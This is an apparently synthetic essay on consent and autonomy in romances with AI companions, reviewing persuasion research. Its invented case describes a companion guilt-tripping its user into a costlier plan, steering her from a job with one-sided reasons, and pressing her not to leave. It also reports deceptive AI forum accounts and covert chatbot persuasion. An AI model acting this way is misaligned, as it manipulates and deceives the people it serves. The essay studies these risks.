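# Consent and autonomy in intimate relationships with a more persuasive AI partner

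## The question, a worked case and the argument to be tested

An AI companion is an AI system that a person uses for an ongoing friendship or romance. The term covers apps sold for this purpose, such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi, as well as general chatbots such as ChatGPT when people use them this way.

An AI partner may know more than its human partner about nearly every subject, have a detailed model of her from months of conversation, and argue better than anyone she has met. Whether these inequalities undermine her consent and autonomy depends partly on how much AI systems influence people, which experiments can measure. It is also a question for philosophy and law, where people have long had to decide when one person's influence over another invalidates an agreement.

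### How people come to have an AI companion

Companies openly market companion apps as romantic partners. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five widely used apps, quotes a store listing that offers a "Friend, Romantic Partner, Virtual Wife, or Loving Boyfriend". Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, says these products feel like somebody because they have a named persona that stays consistent, a memory of past exchanges, and a conversational style tuned to seem personal. The provider, the company that runs the system and can change or withdraw it, stays out of sight.

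Many people with AI partners seem not to have been looking for one. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, the main Reddit forum for people with AI partners. In 10.2% of cases the relationship had grown unintentionally out of practical use, such as help with a project, and in 6.5% the person had set out to find a companion. The ratio is suggestive at best, because most cases were unclassified and the classification was done by a language model, with only moderate agreement from a second model. Members mentioned relationships with ChatGPT or other OpenAI systems in 36.7% of cases, with Character.AI in 2.6% and with Replika in 1.6%, though Replika's users have their own forum and may post there instead.

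The same forum had more than 27,000 members when Pataranutaporn and colleagues wrote. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), based on data collected in the last three months of 2025, reports over 75,000. It also describes a shift from role-play apps to general-purpose chatbots. This shift matters for consent because someone who downloads a girlfriend app has at least chosen to have one, but a person who drifts into a romance with a chatbot while editing a novel may never have faced that choice.

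Estimates of how common this is depend heavily on how pollsters ask. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots. A chart from that survey, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), shows that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4%, or around ten million people, use them for companionship. Among adults under 30, the shares are 20% and 7%, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

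*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a national survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much larger figure, counting 27% of online US adults as "AI companion users". But using a chatbot for amusement was enough to qualify, and two-thirds of the group had done so. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of online adults. These narrower figures agree fairly well with the Pew survey and with Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* (2025), a poll in which 6% of US adults said they had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot.

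A later poll is harder to reconcile with these results. In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), 35% of respondents said they had used a companion app at least once, and 8% called themselves frequent users. Since about half of adults use no chatbot, many respondents were probably counting ordinary chatbots as companion apps.

Younger people report much more use. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion. Lange cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 US teenagers in which 72% had used an AI companion. People in relationships now use AI for romance too. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites a survey of US adults aged 18 to 30 in which 15% of those dating, engaged or married regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated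 a romantic partner.

### Three gaps between partners

People who worry about a "smarter" partner usually mean several things at once. One is general knowledge, such as languages, medicine, money and how institutions work. Another is the ability to model the other person, or predict what she will feel, want and do. A third is persuasive skill, the ability to change what someone believes or does by talking to them. A large gap in any of these is a capability asymmetry.

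In human couples, one partner may know more about the world, be more persuasive or understand the other person better, and a person can have any one of these advantages without the other two. A heart surgeon may know far more than her husband about most things and still fail to notice when he is upset or fail to talk him into a holiday he does not want. A woman who left school at sixteen may, after thirty years of marriage to a historian, be able to tell from the way he puts down his keys how the evening will go. He cannot read her as well, although he knows more about the world and wins most of their arguments. A gifted salesman on a third date may be very hard to refuse while knowing little about the world and almost nothing about his date.

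An AI companion could have all three advantages at once, which few human partners do. For current systems, the advantage in general knowledge is the easiest to accept. But the person still knows more about her own work, body and family, since the system has only what she or another source supplies.

The user tends to tell the system a great deal about herself. Ma, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people with experience of AI romance for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* and found that their privacy boundaries loosened as intimacy grew, and that the AI partners sometimes encouraged them to disclose personal details. In the Elon survey, 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people, and the same share agreed that AI "understands me better than most people". The second answer is about a feeling, and a system can make someone feel understood without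 modelling her accurately, as a horoscope can. The user probably understands the system poorly, because she sees its replies but not how the provider trained or instructed it.

Whether AI systems also out-argue people, and by how much, is a matter for measurement.

### Consent, autonomy, persuasion and coercion

Consent is agreement that changes what someone else may do. For example, a patient's consent allows a surgeon to make a cut that would otherwise be an assault. Consent is valid when it makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. A person can say yes, or even sign a form, without giving valid consent. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) draws on a standard analysis from medical ethics with three criteria for valid consent. Textbooks usually list them as competence to decide, adequate information, and voluntariness.

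Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own beliefs, desires and decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) equates autonomous agents with self-governing ones, but cautions that governing oneself does not guarantee more options in future or the opportunities one most wants. Philosophers dispute what self-government does require. The same encyclopedia's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that various sceptics reject the idea of a self-governing individual who can be considered apart from culture and social relations. Their doubt has some force for anyone in love, because partners shape each other's beliefs and desires all the time. Autonomy therefore cannot mean freedom from a partner's influence, or almost nobody in a relationship would have it.

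Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them, without force or threats. It includes both careful arguments and well-timed compliments. Some persuasion may be manipulation, which is influence that works by bypassing or corrupting a person's reasoning, though philosophers disagree about how to define it.

Coercion is the use of force or threats to control what someone does. In *Coercion*, Kiener distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation, and gives sex and medical treatment as cases in which coercion invalidates consent. Anderson (2010) writes in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* that most philosophers have followed Robert Nozick's 1969 account, in which a coercer uses threats to put pressure on another person's will.

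### The case of Nora

Nora is an invented person. She is 34, competent by any ordinary test, and has talked every day for a year with a companion on a paid app. She knows that it is an AI system. People in real AI romances often combine that knowledge with sincere attachment. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 30 of them, describes relationships that users perceive as authentic although virtual. A year is not unusual either, since eight of the 17 people Ma and colleagues interviewed had more than a year's experience of AI romance.

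During the year Nora makes three choices at the companion's prompting.

1. The upgrade. Late one evening, after a bad day at work, Nora reads a message in which the companion tells her that it hates losing parts of their conversations, and that the premium plan would let it remember more. The plan costs $70 a month where she has been paying $10. It does extend the memory. She moves to it that night.

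2. The job. A firm abroad offers Nora a post she has wanted for years. Over two weeks the companion gives her reasons to decline: her father's health, the rents in the new city, how lonely she was after her last move. Every one of them is true. It never brings up the reasons for going, which Nora could have listed herself. She turns the job down.

3. The stay. Nora decides that the relationship is taking up too much of her life and writes that she is leaving. The companion replies with memories from their year together and asks her not to end it like this. She stays.

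Each episode has some basis in what people report. *Playing Games with My Heart* examined companion apps before and after subscribing, because much of what they offer requires payment. In the Elon survey, 39% of companion users had used AI to think about their career or education, and 46% trusted its information and advice completely or a lot. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) studies companions that press users not to leave, drawing on diaries and interviews with 16 young adults who had a current or past AI romance. This doesn't show that Nora is typical. Most companion users in the Elon survey said they would rather talk to friends and family than to AI, and 36% would not miss it at all.

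The companion never threatens Nora, so the problem is not coercion. It also does not lie to her about the job. Its most likely falsehood that year is the remark about hating to lose their conversations, and whether that is false depends on whether the system has feelings. It is also unclear whether her choices were bad, since the longer memory may be worth $70 to her and her father may really need her nearby.

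The choices also differ in whether they raise questions of consent, autonomy or both. Upgrading is clearly a matter of consent, because Nora permits the provider to take more of her money. Turning down the job gives no one permission to do anything, so if something went wrong with that choice, the problem was with her autonomy. Staying involves both, since she continues to permit the charges and the use of what she discloses, and also decides how to spend her evenings.

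### The asymmetry argument

The worry about Nora can be set out as an argument with three premises.

- Premise 1: The AI system far surpasses the user in at least one of three respects: general knowledge, the ability to model the other, or persuasive skill.
- Premise 2: The user therefore cannot reliably notice or resist influence that goes against her interests.
- Premise 3: Choices produced by such influence are not valid consent, and they are not autonomous choices.
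- Conclusion: The choices she makes at the system's prompting, including the choice to stay in the relationship, lack validity.

This claim is about whether Nora's choices are valid, and it can hold even if she wasn't harmed. A patient whose surgeon operates without valid consent has grounds for complaint even if the operation cures her. Similarly, Nora could be delighted with the premium plan and still not have validly agreed to it.

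The "therefore" in premise 2 needs an account of how a gap in knowledge or skill leaves someone unable to notice or resist bad influence. One partner's superiority does not by itself show that the other is helpless. The historian in the earlier example wins the arguments, but his wife may still do as she pleases. The word "reliably" also matters, because nobody resists bad influence every time. The failure has to be worse than what people ordinarily live with among friends, advertisers and spouses.

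Premise 3 is also too narrow to support the conclusion. It covers only choices produced by influence against the user's interests, while the conclusion covers every choice made at the system's prompting. If the companion's reasons about the job served Nora well, premise 3 as written does not apply to her decision. A defender could accept a narrower conclusion, but would then have to show, for each choice, that the influence was adverse and that it made the difference. Or the defender could strengthen premise 3 to cover any influence the user could not have resisted had it been adverse. That would support the full conclusion, but it requires a much more demanding premise, which implies that even good advice from an overwhelming adviser invalidates the choice.

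The premises need different kinds of evidence. Experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders test the least certain part of premise 1, the claim about persuasive skill. The growth of AI capabilities affects both premises 1 and 2, since a gap that is modest or resistible now may not stay that way.

Premise 2 depends on how much influence a system gains from knowing the particular user and from her attachment to it. Because the premise is about influence against the user's interests, it also matters how power is divided among user, system and provider, and which of them would want to exert such influence and which could.

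Work in philosophy and law bears on premise 3. If inequality between partners never invalidates consent on its own, the fault must lie in the kind of influence, and the argument then depends mostly on how persuasion, seduction and manipulation are distinguished. Courts have long decided cases fairly similar to Nora's under the doctrine of undue influence, which allows a transaction to be set aside because one party abused influence over the other. Fiduciary ethics, which governs people entrusted with another's interests, suggests another way to reach a similar conclusion. A choice might be open to challenge because the stronger party broke a duty, regardless of the weaker party's state of mind.

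Safeguards mostly target premise 2 by making adverse influence rarer or easier to notice and resist. Nora herself may object to them. She may say that she is an adult who knows what she is talking to, and that discounting her choices in the name of her autonomy shows little respect for it.

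## How much more persuasive AI systems are than people

For a few years, AI systems and ordinary people looked about equally persuasive. A 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies, which Tadepalli (2026) summarises in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found this result on average, but the people in such experiments were often online crowd workers. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with much stronger human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whose minds the persuaders tried to change. They preregistered all four, committing to the design and main analyses before collecting any data.

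### Laypeople, champions and professionals

Three of the experiments measured changes in opinion. Each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, spent about 14 minutes in a text conversation with a person or an AI system arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. Participants weren't told which they were talking to. The researchers compared the change with that in a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. An effect of five points means that average agreement was five points higher than it would have been after a non-political chat.

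The AI persuaders were models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to lead with information. The first group of human persuaders was a representative sample of the UK public. The "selected laypeople" were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a three-week persuasion tournament. The elite debaters, who also chose the issues, had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

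| Human persuaders | Pay and prizes | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour; about £8 a conversation; £1,000 top prize | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; £1,000 top prize | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
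| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; about £8.50 a conversation; £1,000 top prize | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour; about £10 a conversation; £1,000 top prize | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours' paid preparation, 7 hours' practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was more persuasive than people on all ten issues and in almost every subgroup of listeners. Its lead was 8.7 points among listeners who initially agreed fairly little with the stance (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those who initially agreed fairly strongly (the 75th). It was 5.4 points among listeners who already knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew little. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the skill of each layperson and debater, and the best, a coached debater, fell four points short of AI's average.

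Premise 1 of the asymmetry argument compares the AI system with its user. Most users are not debating champions, so the random laypeople are the best stand-in for someone like Nora. They moved opinion by 4.7 points, while AI moved it by about 13, nearly three times as far. The claim about persuasive skill therefore looks right for most people in short written arguments about policy, even with models that are no longer the newest.

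### What a few points mean for one person

These figures are averages, so they don't show how much the effect varies from person to person. For example, AI's 4.6-point lead over elite debaters could mean that everyone who talked to AI moved 4.6 points further than they would have with a debater, a difference few of them would notice. The average would be the same if ninety out of a hundred people moved no further than they would have with a debater and the other ten moved 46 points further, enough to take someone from clear opposition to clear support.

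Real conversations seem closer to the lopsided case. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 argue with people and asked them to rate their belief after each of its messages. Of the 84 people in this analysis, 44 moved by about 4 points on average. The other 40 moved by about 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back. The analyst chooses how many groups the method sorts people into, so the true divide may be less clean.

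A modest average shift can also change many decisions if many people are already close to switching sides. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested one openly persuasive AI conversation about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The conversation moved people's views by an average of 0.49 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about 12 points on a 0–100 scale. On a yes-or-no version of the question, it shifted answers by 21 percentage points towards the side the AI had argued.

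If Nora had started at 85 out of 100 in favour of the job abroad, a 12-point shift against it would still have left her wanting to go, but if she had started at 55, it could have kept her at home. None of these results gives the probability that a particular person will do what an AI system urges, and none shows that anyone was unable to resist. The 44 people whose views barely changed did resist, at least on that topic and that day.

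### Where the advantage comes from

Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to close the gap by improving the humans. They gave 43 of the debaters a tool for studying the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against it, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. After eight hours of this they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could easily be chance. Measured against the AI systems in the same experiment, their deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table uses AI's average over all three opinion experiments.)

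Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. Normally its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while an elite debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers therefore tested a version that wrote about as little as the debaters and waited about as long before replying. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

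The AI's advantage over the best humans seems to come mostly from how much it can write in the time available. Per message, it did about as well as a coached champion. The slowed-down AI moved opinion by nearly 10 points, about twice as far as the random laypeople did, although the two figures come from different experiments. A companion that texts at a human pace would lose its advantage over a champion debater but probably keep most of its advantage over an ordinary person.

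Quantity seems to help partly because it gives listeners more information. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Slowing the AI down also cut listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, while their sense of being understood fell by only about 7.

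The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, though. The coached debaters had increased their claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies a total of four or five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. The test also changed length and speed together, so it cannot separate the effect of reading more from that of having less time to think of objections. The rules also put the humans at a disadvantage, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply.

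Premise 2 says people cannot reliably notice bad influence, and one result bears on that claim. False claims persuaded listeners about as well as true ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation). This is a narrow failure, since spotting a wrong statistic about housing policy is different from spotting that someone is working against you. But a person who relies on catching an AI system's false statements will probably miss many of them.

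The throughput finding fits Nora's choice about the job better than her choice about the premium plan. During the two weeks she spent deciding about the job, her companion had time to give her many reasons, all of them true. The message about the premium plan contained only one fact and one appeal to her feelings, so the number of claims does not explain why it worked.

### From opinions to actions

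All three of Nora's choices were actions, and a change in someone's opinion is an uncertain guide to what they will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared several AI persuasion strategies and found that how well a strategy changed attitudes did not predict how well it changed behaviour. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the least effective way to get them to sign a petition.

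Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested behaviour directly in their last experiment. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. This time the researchers instructed the AI to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised giving by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

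Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away part of a pound may not predict how people make real donations. The objection seems right, and it applies even more strongly to paying $70 a month for a subscription or taking a job abroad. Still, the experiment shows that AI's advantage can extend beyond changing people's answers on a rating scale.

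Most of the effect on opinions fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on how much they gave. More of the effect remains over shorter periods. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of it remained after one month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found changes in moral judgement that lasted two weeks, but in only 47 people.

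Persuasion's effects fade, which is some comfort if the worry is that AI will permanently change people's political views, but less so when people make a decision before the effects fade. Nora upgraded the same night, and the firm abroad will probably have hired someone else by the time the companion's arguments wear off.

### Paying people to listen

Critics mostly accept these results but doubt that they carry over to ordinary life. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have agreed to read long messages from a source they tend to trust. When one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections used AI chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that the hard part is getting people's attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*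 (2025) makes a similar point about campaigns, which can show a video to people who never asked for it but cannot make them chat with a bot.

Linch gives real-world effects more weight than experiments and ranks current AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and drawing attention. But Linch also describes a controlled test that probably understated what AI could do. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments by GPT-4o, the model ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers from a Reddit debating forum. When researchers in Zurich secretly let the same model post on that forum, its accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile for changing people's minds. The accounts also lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor.

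The objection about attention has little force against AI companions. A person who talks to her companion every evening already gives it the attention that political campaigns struggle to get. She opens the app herself and reads what it sends. The subjects on which it might influence her, such as her money, her plans and the relationship itself, come up without the companion having to steer the conversation.

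The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is a more serious challenge because it tested a chatbot that people had got used to. They built a chatbot platform, which 3,160 people used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation on the subject moved opinion in a different group by 0.36, about ten times as much. On the yes-or-no question, the open conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted it by about 1, which could be chance.

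One reason the effect was small is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw a mention. A companion discussing its user's own life would not have this limitation. But rare mentions don't fully explain the result. Among people whose chatbot argued its side at least once, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and people with more openings for such arguments were no more persuaded. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open conversation, and passing remarks may persuade only weakly.

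Users also partly noticed the chatbot's influence. Compared with the control group, they rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to keep using it. That counts somewhat against premise 2, at least for hints from a general-purpose assistant. But Nora's companion openly argued its point about the job for two weeks, and this experiment didn't test anything like that.

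### Voice, familiarity and long relationships

Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI companion is better than a human partner or close friend at changing someone's mind. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the persuaders and listeners were strangers who communicated only by text. Other studies cover parts of this comparison.

The study by Moore and colleagues is the closest to Nora's decision about the job. They asked 106 people for a real decision in their own lives, turned it into a statement such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role", and had GPT-5 argue against whichever way the person leaned. This changed people's ratings of the statement significantly more than a conversation on an unrelated topic did. The study recorded those ratings just after the conversation, not what people went on to do. Still, it suggests that knowing more about their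 own lives than the AI does doesn't fully protect people against its arguments.

There is little evidence on how persuasive AI is by voice. In the same study, another 24 people spoke aloud with GPT-5, with a transcript on screen, and it persuaded them too. The study had no human speakers for comparison, and people may well be more persuasive when speaking than when typing. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this possibility but cite earlier research that gives some reason to doubt it, in which video made political messages only slightly more persuasive and high-quality listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

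Unlike Nora, their participants also did not know whether they were talking to AI. That knowledge may make people easier to persuade. In experiments described in Tomaino (2026), *From People to Prompts*, participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with an AI system that some of them believed was a person. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Many people saw little point in arguing because they thought AI had no real opinion to change. It is unclear whether this holds for someone who treats her AI companion as a partner. If she quarrels with it as she would with a boyfriend, she may resist more than these participants did.

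Most studies that follow the same people over weeks have not compared AI persuaders with human ones. Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, recorded 770 Italians who each had four weekly conversations with the same model about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation, but the dataset includes no human persuaders. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to ChatGPT by text or voice every day for 28 days, which shifted their preferences about turning to AI for emotional support. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran month-long trials of deliberately friendly AI and measured attachment and reliance, but did not test whether the AI could win an argument.

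Familiarity could matter more than skill. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an older forum essay, guesses that friends and partners influence people's views far more than brief contact with strangers, but admits that data on this are hard to get. If so, a husband of thirty years might be more persuasive to his wife than any AI system she met this morning, however many facts it could produce. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts. But Nora has talked with her AI companion every day for a year, so it may have the advantage of familiarity too.

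## What knowledge of the user and the user's attachment add

A year of daily conversation could give Nora's companion two advantages over a stranger. It may have enough information about her to pick the arguments most likely to persuade her, and she may have grown so attached that she wants to please it or finds it hard to leave. These advantages need separate evidence because either can exist without the other.

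### What a companion can learn about its user

A companion learns about the user mainly from what she tells it. A language model does not retain past conversations by itself, so developers add a memory. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trials of deliberately friendly AI, a second model summarised each conversation, including facts about the user, her preferences and emotions, and any advice the AI had given. The software then added the summary to the AI's instructions for the next conversation.

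*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws on social penetration theory, which holds that people grow closer by sharing personal things, and then share more because they are close. A companion's memory of what the user has shared could strengthen this cycle. One woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* found her companion more endearing as the app learned about her. Another took her companion's recall of a small detail as a sign that it really cared.

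Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested part of this cycle. They had 992 people ask an AI for advice about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the AI had a memory of earlier sessions, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the person. People's messages included more personal details over the five days with every version, and the number rose faster with memory. The difference was small and came from an exploratory analysis. People in the memory group did not report disclosing more than the others, so they may not have realised they were.

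A system can also infer things the user never said. The software in *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) infers people's motives from chat logs or records of ordinary computer use. It begins with plain observations, such as which documents someone opened and what she changed. A language model then looks for observations that conflict or form a pattern, and proposes a motive that would explain them. It repeats this on its own proposals, across several days, to reach more general conclusions. For example, if someone switches between three note-taking apps, spends an hour on keyboard shortcuts and abandons a half-written outline, the software might conclude that she enjoys setting up productivity systems more than using them.

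Ratings of these conclusions averaged 1.17 for depth on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −0.37 for an earlier method. Their accuracy ratings averaged 1.30, compared with 1.72 for the earlier method, so they were, if anything, a little less reliable. Zhao and colleagues designed the software to help people and did not test its use for persuasion. But a companion with similar abilities might infer from a year of messages that guilt about her father influences Nora more than money does, even if she has never said so.

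Software can already infer motives from everyday records with moderate accuracy, which gives some support to the part of premise 1 about modelling the other person. None of these studies shows that a system understands its user better than her friends do. Knowing her motives would help the system influence her only if tailored arguments work better than general ones.

### Whether tailored messages persuade better

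The best-known evidence for personalisation, or adapting a message to information about the listener, comes from a 900-person experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) that compared GPT-4 with human persuaders. According to the summary in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 with personal information about the listener had a 64.4% success rate, and its odds of persuading were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such information. Both figures express the same finding, because raising even odds by 81.2% gives a 64.4% chance.

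But in that comparison, GPT-4 had the personal information and the humans did not, so part of the gain may have come from GPT-4 being the better persuader even without it. To isolate the effect of personalisation, researchers have to compare the same AI with and without the information, and those comparisons give much less consistent results.

Studies of whether personalisation makes AI more persuasive have had mixed results. Matz and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 people and found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the reader's preferences or psychological profile. A much larger study of 19 models found only a small benefit. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) also describes a research team that ran three experiments and identified personalisation as its AI's most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, the team added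 a group that received no personalisation and found no significant difference.

In their own experiment, Dalmiere and colleagues had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, chosen because Salvi's participants had often changed their minds about them. GPT-4's texts, tailored to each reader's profile, moved opinion no further than a neutral text did. This shows that a tailored message can fail to persuade, but the experiment included no untailored GPT-4 text, so it doesn't measure the effect of personalisation either.

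Personalisation can also go wrong if it relies on false information about the user. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people six short charity appeals, half by human writers and half by GPT-4.5, and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were general, and some were tailored to the opposite kind of person. For example, a religious, right-leaning older man might read an appeal meant for a young, left-leaning woman with no religion.

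In the first experiment, with 658 people, mismatched appeals raised less money, while matched appeals did no better than general ones. In the second, with 642 people, each matched appeal received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for each general one and 11.0% for each mismatched one. Matching an appeal to the reader therefore raised about a quarter of a cent more at most. A companion that guesses at its user's motives could also guess wrong and lose influence as a result.

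Tailoring may also put people off when it is obvious. Yazan and colleagues gave 407 people in the UK a fictional story about a city planning flood barriers. In the story, experts recommended a budget to cover the project's risks. GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. It used the same arguments with everyone, but told one group that it would explain things in terms of their job, studies or hobbies. A second group got praise and emojis, a third got both, and the rest got neither.

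The plain assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only tailoring or only warmth made it about 7 points less effective on a 100-point scale, while adding both left it about as effective as before. Yazan and colleagues suggest that tailoring and praise may have signalled an intention to persuade. They also note that both changes made the answers easier to read and that tailoring made them longer. When they controlled for length and readability, the losses from tailoring alone and warmth alone were no longer statistically significant.

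None of this detectably affected people's decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Participants had nothing at stake in the fictional city, so they may have changed their minds more easily than they would in real life. Still, if general arguments work this well, withholding information about a user from a system may do little to protect her.

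Akbulut and colleagues tested personal advice, which is closer to Nora's situation, and personalisation again did not help much. After the first day, people with either personalised version were less inclined to take the AI's advice than people with the ordinary one. Memory can't explain this, because the AI had nothing to remember on the first day, but both personalised versions also had extra instructions on how to tailor their replies, which may explain it. The questionnaire group gradually caught up. Neither kind of personalisation made people feel closer to the AI or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. Memory may have made people readier to accept plausible suggestions, but this result was also exploratory.

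The conflicting results probably have several causes. One is the choice of comparison, as with Salvi's experiment. Another is the kind of information used for tailoring. Yazan and colleagues cite Teeny and Matz's argument that tailoring to someone's demographic traits should not help if she doesn't care about those traits, and that tailoring to personality or moral values should work better. That would fit the positive results of Matz and colleagues. A third cause is that the experiments gave the AI little room to use the information it had. Caffier and colleagues limited appeals to 280 characters, Yazan and colleagues kept the arguments fixed, and Akbulut and colleagues told their models not to speculate about people beyond what those people had stated.

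Nora's companion could tailor its arguments much more than the systems in these experiments, because it could draw on a year of conversations to choose which true reasons to give her. Raising her father's health is a very different kind of tailoring from mentioning her hobbies, and it may well be more powerful, but none of these experiments tested it. The benefits of tailoring researchers have measured are small and inconsistent, so a defender of the asymmetry argument cannot simply assume that knowing a user well gives a system much power over her.

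### What a month of friendly AI does

The evidence on attachment is stronger. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to vary how strongly an AI seeks a relationship. A steering vector is a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to the model's internal activity. They assembled thousands of pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding one, and adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely.

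The researchers set the dose by multiplying the vector by a number between −1 and 1. At 1, the AI was warm and sociable, joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had its own experiences. At −1, it was cold and formal. One advantage of this method over written instructions was that users could not easily cancel the effect by asking the AI to behave differently.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one of five versions of an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either their emotional lives or UK policy, and to use a version with or without memory. Each week, participants rated their feelings about the AI on 0-to-100 scales.

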